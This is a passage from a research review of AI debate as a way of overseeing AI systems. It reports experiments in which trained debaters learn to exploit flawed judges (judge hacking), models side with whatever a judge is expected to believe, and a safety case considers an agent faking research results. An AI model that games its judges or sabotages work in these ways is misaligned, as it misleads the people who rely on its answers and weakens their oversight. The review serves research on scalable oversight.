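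Accepting the AI's own answer is a harder standard to beat than consultancy with an adviser who is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges had beaten a leading AI model that was free to choose its own answer. They also point out that real overseers will often know, or guess, what the system under review has concluded. Experimenters could reproduce this by showing judges the AI's answer before the debate, then measuring how often the opposing debater persuades them to reject a wrong answer.

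## What happens when AI systems are trained to win over the judge?

Training pushes an AI system towards whatever wins verdicts. In experiments so far, systems have learned to give better answers and quote more evidence, but some have also learned to exploit their judge's mistakes. Facing an opponent usually reduced this judge hacking without eliminating it. Almost all of these experiments used AI judges, so they show what training does with a flawed judge, but not how well people would do as judges.

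### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in verdicts to cancel out over training, but they worry about systematic errors, which push verdicts in the same direction every time.

Suppose a judge always knows the right answer but presses the wrong button in 20% of debates. A debater who tells the truth wins 80% of the time, and one who lies wins 20%. The mistakes slow training, but with enough debates the system will still learn that telling the truth wins more often.

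Two equally accurate judges can train a system to behave differently. Suppose one judge has a 60% chance of being right on every question, while another is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the other 40% because of a false belief. A system trained to win over the first judge would eventually learn to tell the truth on every question, but one trained on the second would learn to repeat the judge's mistake on 40% of them, and more verdicts would only reinforce this. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges who started with a false belief were right only 44% of the time after a debate, so training on their verdicts would have rewarded the falsehood more often than the truth.

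A preference for a certain style is also a systematic error. Liu and colleagues found an 8.6-point shift for features such as jargon and length, which would give a debater about 59% of verdicts in an otherwise even contest. After 20 debates with such a feature and 20 without, there is about a one-in-three chance that the plain version has won at least as often, so an onlooker might well notice nothing. After 1,000 debates of each kind, that chance is less than 1 in 10,000. An AI system trained on that many debates will almost certainly learn to use the feature, even if the judge doesn't know that it affects the verdict.

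### When a style helps the liar more

This formula gives the chance that a judge picks the correct side:

P(correct side chosen) = *σ*(*m* + *s*·*d*)

As before, *σ* turns log-odds into a probability. The number *m* is the advantage that the evidence gives the correct side, *s* is the weight the judge gives to style, and *d* is the honest debater's lead in style. The value of *d* is 1 if only the honest debater uses a persuasive feature, −1 if only the dishonest debater uses it, and 0 if both or neither do.

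The table uses Liu and colleagues' estimate of 0.366 for *s*. It shows what happens when the evidence alone would make the judge right 60% of the time (*m* ≈ 0.41) and when that figure is 88% (*m* ≈ 1.99).

| Who uses the feature | Accuracy with weak evidence | Accuracy with strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither debater | 60% | 88% |
| Only the honest debater | 68% | 91% |
| Only the dishonest debater | 51% | 84% |
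| Both debaters | 60% | 88% |

When a system trains by debating a copy of itself, both sides can learn the same stylistic feature, and the judge's accuracy returns to where it started. A style that helps true and false answers equally should therefore do little to reduce the judge's accuracy in the long run.

Training debaters to win is dangerous when it rewards styles that help false arguments more than true ones. Ambiguous wording may be one such style, since a debater with the facts on their side has less to gain from being vague. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, mentions early trials with people in which malicious debaters could win this way. If training makes both debaters better at such a style, the dishonest side's lead grows. With the weak evidence in the table, a lead of about 1.1 lowers accuracy to 50%. If the lead grows further, lying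 wins more often than telling the truth, and a system that can choose its own answer will learn to lie.

The model treats *m* as fixed, although words a debater uses for style leave less room for evidence. It also doesn't cover a lone adviser, whose style no opponent can match. In that case, a persuasive feature makes the judge more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong.

### Evidence that persuasion can favour the truth

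Khan and colleagues found an early reason for optimism, although they selected persuasive drafts instead of training their debaters. The most persuasive debaters were comparatively better at arguing for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. The evidence for this link comes mainly from AI judges.

Not every study has found a link between debaters' persuasiveness and judges' accuracy. *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems* describes a 2024 study by Kenton and others in which more persuasive debaters did not make AI judges more accurate, and reports similar results from its own experiments.

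Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates. It debated copies of itself about short stories that the judge could not read. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from each one. They used the judge's average confidence at the end to compare the two speeches.

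Training then pushed the model to prefer speech A over speech B with a probability of *σ*(7(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the judge's final confidence in the debater's side after each speech. If one speech left the judge 8.6 points more confident than the other, the target probability for that speech was about 65%, so even a small effect on the judge changed how the model argued.

The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts from experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. Training the debater raised its win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge was also right four percentage points more often than before when the debater argued against a copy of itself. The researchers never rewarded the debater for the judge's accuracy, so this improvement was a side effect of learning to win.

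Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Quoting probably helps the honest side more, because a story usually contains better evidence for the right answer. Debaters' win rates also carried over almost perfectly to another AI judge, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.51 for consultants, who had apparently learned the quirks of one judge.

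To find out why debate worked better, Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge two consultants arguing for opposite answers.

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Two debaters who could answer each other | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate after a debate than after hearing one consultant, and hearing both cases accounts for seven of those points. The other two could come from the debaters' replies or from the debaters being trained differently from the consultants. Single-round debates, in which nobody could reply, led to equally accurate verdicts. This casts some doubt on Irving and colleagues' premise, which relies on the honest side refuting lies. But the debater model was small even for 2024 and may have been too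 weak to refute much.

### Training against a weaker judge

The most encouraging result so far comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward without doing the task well, and judge hacking is one form of it.

The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard competition-style mathematics problems. The model acted both as a solver, which wrote a solution, and as a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. For example, if the judge accepted the solution six of the eight times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The judge stayed the same throughout training, and the reward calculation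 did not use the correct answers.

For comparison, the team also trained a solver with no critic and another whose reward came from the answer key.

| What decided the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | What happened as training continued |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, after reading the solution | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| The judge, after reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held up |
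| The answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic raised peak accuracy by only two points, 45% of the gap between the solver without a critic and the one with the answer key. The stability matters more, because on a task with no answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they have no relation to it. Accuracy can hide judge hacking. If 75% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts all of them is 75% accurate but does nothing to separate right solutions from wrong ones. Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily as the solver learned to win approval for wrong answers. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic,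 the coefficient stayed stable for much longer.

Slower training may explain some of this stability. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the solver on only half of each batch, and a system that learns more slowly will take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. But when the researchers matched earlier and later versions of the players against each other, both players seemed to have stopped improving less than halfway through training. Slower learning also doesn't readily explain the higher peak.

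### The rules decide who gains

The success depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues then capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players with limits like this.

Compared with the human studies, this is more direct evidence that the amount one side writes can corrupt the verdict in a contest between two sides. However, the judge was an AI, and the solver had no chance to reply. The 150-word limit also has a drawback, because the critic may need more space to explain a subtle mistake.

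Instructions mattered much less than rewards. The researchers told the critic to be honest and impartial, and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it got no reward for conceding. In another test, they told the solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode that instruction too, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. Telling a debater to be honest therefore does little if the judge rewards something else.

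Another round of argument helped when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by limiting it to 50 words and preventing it from reasoning before its verdict. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster, but letting the solver rebut the critique brought accuracy almost back to the level with the normal judge. Although the critic often bluffed and the solver became more aggressive in reply, the rebuttal seems to have helped by turning the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

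Training a critic to convince the judge of the truth also proved hard. In a separate experiment, the critic was rewarded only when the judge reached the correct verdict. It improved slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. Honest debaters may face the same difficulty with people who hold firm beliefs.

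The experiment also supports the worry about systematic error. When the reward came from the answer key, the solver did much better on problems it had practised than on new ones, but the gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems. If they are right, a trick a system learns on a few questions could work on all of them.

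### Better answers, worse verdicts

Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training a language model on people's approval can make its wrong answers more convincing, so that human evaluators make more mistakes. Adding an opposing debater doesn't always solve this problem. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), debaters gave more accurate answers after training but also learned to exploit an AI judge, which increasingly rejected correct answers.

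A solver's answers can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse. Suppose 75% of the solver's answers are right, and the judge accepts 30% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Only 45% of the judge's verdicts are correct, but the solver continues to learn because a right answer is still three times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward.

A developer who wants only the answers might accept this, since the debate ends when training does. But that would be risky if the same model plays both roles, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, because whatever it learns about misleading a judge as the critic may remain when it later answers people's questions.

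Researchers also disagree about how much the critic needs to train. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) used selection as a low-compute substitute for training, picking whichever of several solutions an AI judge rated highest. On programming problems without a critic, stronger selection produced solutions that won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but selecting the critic's most damaging critiques as well made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

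Both results could be right. Selection can only choose among solutions the model already produces, while a solver in training can gradually learn what a fixed critic misses, so a critic that is good enough at the start may not be good enough later. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that critiques helped AI judges only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

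Wen and colleagues had people evaluate answers, and Khan and colleagues had people judge debates, but neither group trained debaters on human verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues came closest, using a judge that had learned from people's decisions. The other training and selection experiments used ordinary AI judges. Results with human judges could differ in either direction, because AI judges may share blind spots with debaters of a similar design, while people get tired, hold grudges and bring their own beliefs.

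### Do models argue better for what they believe?

Training a system to win over a judge should favour honesty if the system argues more persuasively for answers it believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models do this, using four language models and 145 questions of opinion, many of them moral dilemmas. They treated an answer as a model's belief if the model gave it consistently, including when they reworded the question. Each model then argued for both answers in debates against the others, with another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

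All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own answer. The researchers say this supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, without knowing which side the model believed, it rated the arguments that went against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence.

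Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it sometimes does in people, though they doubt how far this applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. Language models learn from similar material and often give similar answers to moral questions. The judge chose the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the judge and debaters shared a view, arguments for that view would win more often even if they were worse. The study is weak evidence that sincerity makes an AI more persuasive.

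The questions also had no correct answers, so the experiment couldn't measure the judges' accuracy. Even if they had, a system that defends what it sincerely believes may be arguing very well for something false.

Before some debates, the researchers let a model choose which side to defend and described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own belief. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to favour, but rarely switched without a description of the judge. In Irving and colleagues' original game, the agents also choose their own answers, so a system that can guess a judge's opinions might win by agreeing with them. Most experiments assign the sides, which prevents this strategy but also means they can't show whether a system would use it.

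### What a safety case has to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The developer would have to show that training has taught the system to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving mostly correct answers, that the system keeps giving such answers after training, and that the remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster.

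The link between winning and being correct depends on what the sketch calls good human input. A model that imitates human judges would decide most debates, so this assumption requires people's systematic errors to be small, since even a perfect imitation would copy them. The model's errors in imitating people must also be small, since they could add new biases.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions before the company resets it, and sabotage requires 50 bad ones. If 1% of its actions are bad, it will take about 10 bad actions, far too few. If a blind spot in the judge lets the rate reach 6%, it will take about 60, which is enough. Buhl and colleagues can't tell where such blind spots will be, so they assume that the system uses every error to do as much damage as possible.

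The sketch proposes testing judges in trial debates, but these tests have gaps. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with the truth, but people who judge mathematics well may judge research plans badly. Where the correct answers are unknown, researchers can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. Nobody knows how small the systematic error has to be. The sketch avoids questions about values, where bias is probably worse, but still predicts that good human input will be one of the hardest parts to secure.

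Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the difficulty goes well beyond debate, because human judgement enters at every stage of training, from choosing data to auditing the finished system. They say researchers have examined the weaknesses of that judgement surprisingly little, and they name five bottlenecks: biased judgement that changes with context, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of the expertise needed to check an answer.

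*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a related workshop proposal by some of the same researchers, lists distortions that psychologists have documented for decades. For example, adding an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, and people often stop searching once they find something good enough. This habit resembles the early stopping in Michael and colleagues' debates. The proposal says these distortions contaminate the feedback that trains commercial AI systems, but it also notes that researchers have rarely studied them in judgements of open-ended text, so it is still unclear how much they affect training.

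Collecting more verdicts doesn't help if they share an error. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that people who combine many pieces of research into one safety assessment will be overconfident if they treat related pieces as independent. Suppose someone judges ten experiments and has a 10% chance of misjudging each. If the mistakes are independent, more than half of the verdicts will be wrong about once in 7,000 times, but if the mistakes all stem from a single misconception, all ten verdicts will be wrong one time in ten.

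## Would an AI judge do better than a human one?

An AI judge will often beat a human one on questions whose answers it already knows. Debate improves the verdicts of some AI judges, makes little difference to others and makes a few worse. AI judges share some human weaknesses, such as siding with the more skilful advocate, and have at least one that people don't seem to share, a preference for text written by AI.

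### Two jobs for an AI judge

Researchers use AI judges mainly because people are slow and expensive. The human judges in the study by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes per session. At that pace, people would need nearly 14,000 hours to make the 75,000 decisions that Carro and colleagues collected from AI judges. They collected 507 from people. Training a system on verdicts could require far more decisions.

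Courts and arbitrators are interested in AI judges for similar reasons. In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle (2026) describes an American Arbitration Association service in which the AI leads and a person reviews its output.

An AI judge can be used to predict human verdicts in an experiment or to replace human judges. It should make the same mistakes as people in the first role and fewer mistakes in the second. If people are often wrong, no model can do both jobs well.

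### Human and AI arguments

De Wynter and Yuan gave their 51 debate transcripts to four models and to human annotators. On average, the models named the second player the winner 62% of the time, compared with 37% for the annotators. The second player was the AI in every debate that included a human.

Nearly half of this gap comes from draws. The annotators called 24% of the debates a draw. Two of the models did so 2% and 4% of the time, and the other two never did. Among debates not called a draw, the annotators chose the second player about 49% of the time and the models about 63%. The remaining 14 points could reflect a preference for AI arguments or for whoever speaks second. Letting the human speak second in half of the debates would have separated these explanations.

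The models also contradicted their own scores more often than people did. Excluding draws, they chose the side they had given fewer points 41% of the time, compared with 27% for people. De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models didn't understand the debates. That is a strong conclusion to draw when people made the same error, only less often. The models are also old now.

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports better evidence that models prefer AI writing, from an experiment that showed every pair of texts in both orders. Models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. On average, the models chose the AI's description more often than people did. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices. The gap was widest for product descriptions written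 by GPT-4, which the five models chose 77% to 95% of the time and people chose 36% of the time.

The models showed no clear preference for their own writing over other models'. Żatuchin estimates that a model chose its own text 1.9 percentage points more often (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6) than expected from its general preference for AI text and the text's general appeal. The study would almost certainly have detected a five-point preference.

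Nobody told the models which texts were written by AI, and Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, suggests that they may not have been responding to AI authorship as such. One alternative is that the human texts were poorly written, but Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, point out that these were real product descriptions, abstracts and Wikipedia plot summaries, and that experts typically write the first two. People also preferred the human product descriptions to GPT-4's.

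Familiarity may be a better explanation. Żatuchin cites research by Wataoka and others in which AI judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. This resembles how people mistake ease of reading for truth, although the text that is most predictable to a model may not be the easiest for a person to read.

In a debate between two AI systems, a judge's preference for AI-written prose favours neither side. That preference could matter if a human expert argued against an AI, or if an honest AI debater relied on quotations from people while its opponent used its own words.

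### Rating speeches

Models don't rate all machine-written text highly. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 opening speeches from IBM's tests of Project Debater. Human annotators had already scored the speeches from 1 to 5. The larger models ranked the speeches much as people did, and some agreed with individual annotators as closely as the annotators agreed with each other.

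However, the stronger models gave lower scores, especially to speeches from older automatic systems. One of them, Qwen-72B, gave human experts' speeches about 4 on average, as people did, but gave GPT-2's about 1.5, almost two points less than people had. A model can therefore put speeches in the right order while disagreeing with people about how good they are. This matters little if the judge only has to pick a winner, but it would matter if a developer used the scores as rewards.

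Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. The five best judges, including two models from other developers, all rated these above the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so it is unclear whether GPT-4.1 outperformed the experts or the judges just preferred its prose. The experts' speeches were also transcripts of spoken performances, which may read less smoothly than text written to be read. By contrast, Li and colleagues' experienced debaters rated human debates slightly above those of the much newer GPT-5.4.

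### Does debate make an AI judge more accurate?

Most of the early evidence comes from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). Gemini 1.5 Pro argued about nine sets of questions, and four models acted as judges, three of them weaker than the debaters. The judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but a harder test is to compare debate with the judge answering alone.

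When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, debate passed this test for every judge except the weakest. Giving the judge the article worked even better. On text questions where the judge and debaters had the same information, such as mathematics and logic, GPT-3.5 gained from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debate than alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself.

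Kenton and colleagues also tested cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In consultancy, where the AI argued alone, judges were about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, where an opponent argued against it, they rejected many more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones. On the questions with a hidden article, the AI's own answer was right 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate overall with consultancy than with debate. A developer may still prefer debate for training, where catching the AI's mistakes could matter more than overall accuracy.

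The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues used newer judges, with debates by Claude Opus 4.5 on the same ten topics that people judged.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No (*p* = 0.068) |
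| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |

The leading AI judges finished far ahead of people, but they also started far ahead because they could already answer most of the questions correctly, while about half of the people started with a false belief. The table therefore can't show that AI systems are better at judging arguments. On questions that neither a person nor a model could answer alone, the models wouldn't have this advantage. The result for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, shows that a debate can lead a judge to abandon a correct answer.

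The researchers instructed some models to hold a false belief, to imitate people who have one. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. Among people with false beliefs, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. But a model that keeps a belief it was told to hold may be following instructions, so these results aren't good evidence that AI judges are harder to persuade than people.

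Some models are now stronger than any in the table. They would probably make better judges, but in debate the judge is supposed to be weaker than the debaters, and the debaters have improved too.

### Agreement with people is not accuracy

Rahman and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o judge like their human participants by giving it their demographic details and views about COVID-19. With these personas, it was right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. People were right in 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona in 69.8%.

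It is unclear why imitating people made the model more accurate, when half of them were sceptical of mainstream science. The personas also didn't make its verdicts more like theirs. GPT-4o agreed with people in 67.9% of debates without a persona and 66.1% with one. These figures imply that when a person was wrong, GPT-4o was also wrong nearly half the time without a persona, but only about 30% of the time with one. The personas seem to have made GPT-4o better suited to replacing human judges, but worse at simulating them.

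A model can agree with people on most questions and still have low accuracy. Suppose people are right about 70% of a set of questions, each with two possible answers. A model that agrees with them on 95% of the questions must be right on between 65% and 75%. A model that is right on 90% can agree with them on at most 80%. A developer who chose between these two models by their agreement with people would reject the more accurate one.

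Many of the topics in de Wynter and Yuan's debates are matters of opinion, where agreement with human judges may be the only thing researchers can measure. Low agreement on these topics shows that the models are poor stand-ins for human audiences, but not that their verdicts are wrong.

### When the judge stops checking

Even a good critic is of little use to a judge who doesn't check the critic's claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a critic of equal strength agreed or disagreed with each answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. Neither the strong model nor the critic had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong, and the judge could see the whole problem.

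The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct answers and identifying incorrect ones. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges did their own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Correct verdicts with the judge's own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
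| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, programming | 1.4, not significant | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, programming | −0.2, not significant | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairs, critics made judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer, and about as likely as before to reject a right one. When the critics made mistakes, they also mostly approved wrong answers rather than inventing flaws. Accepting a wrong answer is the more harmful mistake in training because it rewards bad work, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Unlike the judges that leaned towards approval, Claude Opus 4.5 was too reluctant to accept correct answers when it saw them without any arguments.

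In the two unsuccessful pairs, the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. But these critics were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because the two problems occurred together, five pairs of models aren't enough to show which one prevented debate from helping.

In the successful pairs, rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A single independent critique may therefore be enough when the judge can see all the evidence, though these experiments didn't test whether rebuttals are useful in training.

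### Twenty AI judges and fifteen hard cases

In court, a verdict should depend more on the case than on who argues it. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this with 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. The original judges had disagreed in each case, so the researchers treated the cases as having no settled right answer.

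Four models of varying skill wrote arguments for both sides of every case. The researchers then drew an argument for each side at random, always from two different models, and asked an AI judge to decide. They ran 24,000 of these contests with 20 judges, counting the same model with different reasoning settings as separate judges.

Because each advocate was equally likely to get either side, a judge who ignored the advocates would let each win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the distance from an even split:

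*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the number of contests each advocate won, and *n* is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, *p* is 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, *p* ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 depending on the judge, so the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

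A low *p* doesn't always mean that a judge is independent, because a judge that decides by coin toss also has a *p* of zero. GPT-5-nano, on its lowest reasoning setting, had the lowest average *p*. But Suttle and Lillis also had judges decide a case without arguments, then showed them only an argument for the other side. GPT-5-nano switched 82% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, switched 7% to 11% of the time. GPT-5-nano probably seemed independent in the two-sided contests because it couldn't tell which argument was stronger.

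The order of the arguments also mattered. When the researchers reran the contests between the strongest and weakest advocates with the arguments in the opposite order, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 11% of them and GPT-5-nano in 58%. Of the 20 judges, three consistently leaned towards the argument presented first and five towards the one presented second. Many of the others also changed their verdicts, but without leaning consistently either way.

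Claude models had a different weakness. One version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched its decision in 11% of cases when it was given an argument for the other side with no reminder of what it had decided. It switched in 55% when the same argument came as a user's reply to that decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. A judge with this weakness would be a poor choice for consultancy, but hearing two opposing advocates should largely remove the problem, because there is no single user to agree with.

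A judge who sides with the stronger advocate may be right to do so, since that advocate may have found a better legal point. To test this, the researchers had each of two advocate models argue against a copy of itself, with one copy given a summary of the arguments made in the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin. Legal content therefore seems to have some effect on who wins, though the experiment can't show how much of the stronger advocates' success came from content and how much from style.

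Nobody knows whether human judges would be harder to sway. Suttle notes that finding out would require experiments on the judges themselves. In AI debate, two copies of the same model should be about equally skilled advocates, so a judge's preference for the more skilled one should do less damage than in court. The order of the arguments could still decide the verdict. Researchers can measure this effect in an AI judge by showing it the same debate in both orders, whereas a human judge would remember the first reading.

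## What makes a judge harder to mislead?

A majority vote among several judges is more accurate than a single judge if most of them would have been right on their own, and less accurate if most would have been wrong. Format rules can remove particular presentation cues, but honest debaters lose something too. Checklists and judge training seem sensible, but most of the evidence for them comes from courts or from comparisons between judges. In one study, asking AI advisers to settle their disagreement before the judge decided raised accuracy, but the judges were AI models.

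### Several judges instead of one

Voting cancels out mistakes that judges make independently. A majority of three is right if all three judges are right or if exactly two are. If each judge is right with probability *p*, the chance of this is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.6, that is 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65%.

| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
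| 60% | 65% | 71% |
| 45% | 43% | 39% |

An overall average can hide how badly judges do on questions where a common belief misleads them. Suppose these make up 30% of questions, and each judge is right 35% of the time on them and 70% of the time on the rest. If seven judges vote independently and the majority decides, accuracy rises from 70% to 87% on the ordinary questions but falls from 35% to 20% on the misleading ones. Overall accuracy still rises, from about 60% to 67%, even though a lie about a misleading question now wins 80% of the time instead of 65%. Training an AI system on these verdicts would reward that lie more often than training it on a single judge's verdicts.

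Carro and colleagues tried voting with human judges, following a proposal by Voudouris and others that juries might reduce judge hacking. They grouped 216 people who had each judged a debate alone into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. They also tried weighting each vote by the judge's confidence, so one very confident judge could outvote two hesitant ones.

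| Groups of three | Majority vote, before → after debate | Confidence-weighted vote, before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Most members began with a true belief | 66.7% → 83.3% | 72.2% → 86.1% |
| Most members began with a false belief | 19.4% → 41.7% | 19.4% → 44.4% |
| All groups | 43.1% → 62.5% | 45.8% → 65.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the debate, since the members became 13 points more accurate individually. Voting added about as much as it would if the members erred independently. In the three experiments that supplied these judges, individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate. A majority of three such people would then be right 63% of the time, and the groups were right 62.5% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more of the 72 groups, which could easily be chance.

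Groups in which most members began with a false belief were still wrong more often than right. Adding members to such groups would probably make them less accurate.

Discussion didn't help either. After reading a debate, 127 people talked it over in small online groups for three to ten minutes, while a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Among those who began with a false belief, accuracy stayed at 48% while average confidence rose from 63% to 68%. Another 105 people each had a discussion with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could be due to chance.

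### Does it help if the judges differ?

If shared beliefs are the problem, a group of people with different beliefs should make fewer of the same errors. Carro and colleagues tested diversity only on panels of AI judges, which they instructed to hold true or false beliefs. Some panels consisted of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and others drew on five models with different invented backgrounds.

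Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Accuracy in the panels of copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of panel is clear (*p* < 0.001). Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time among copies and 11.1% of the time in mixed panels, but they gave up a wrong answer only 8.6% of the time among copies, compared with 27.8% in mixed panels. Forcing three copies to reach a consensus, rather than letting them disagree, lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

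The mixed panels differed in both their models and their invented backgrounds, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. It also didn't test voting by mixed panels, and beliefs assigned by instruction are a poor substitute for real ones.

Judges built on different models can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which an automated judge called Jev was confidently wrong. A jury of three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them. Some of the answer labels may have been wrong, which would exaggerate the overlap. But across the tasks in the study, the juries did not reliably beat the best single judge.

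*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that using varied AI judges doesn't make supervision trustworthy when making an answer plausible is easier than checking it. It proposes that judges commit to their own answer before using the one under review, so that they have something to compare it with. This proposal concerns a single AI answer, as in consultancy, and requires a judge who can work out an answer. With people, committing early might also make a mistake harder to correct. Carro and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this happens, because all its judges chose an answer before the debate.

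### Rules for the debaters

Other remedies restrict the debaters, so that a cue is no longer available to either side.

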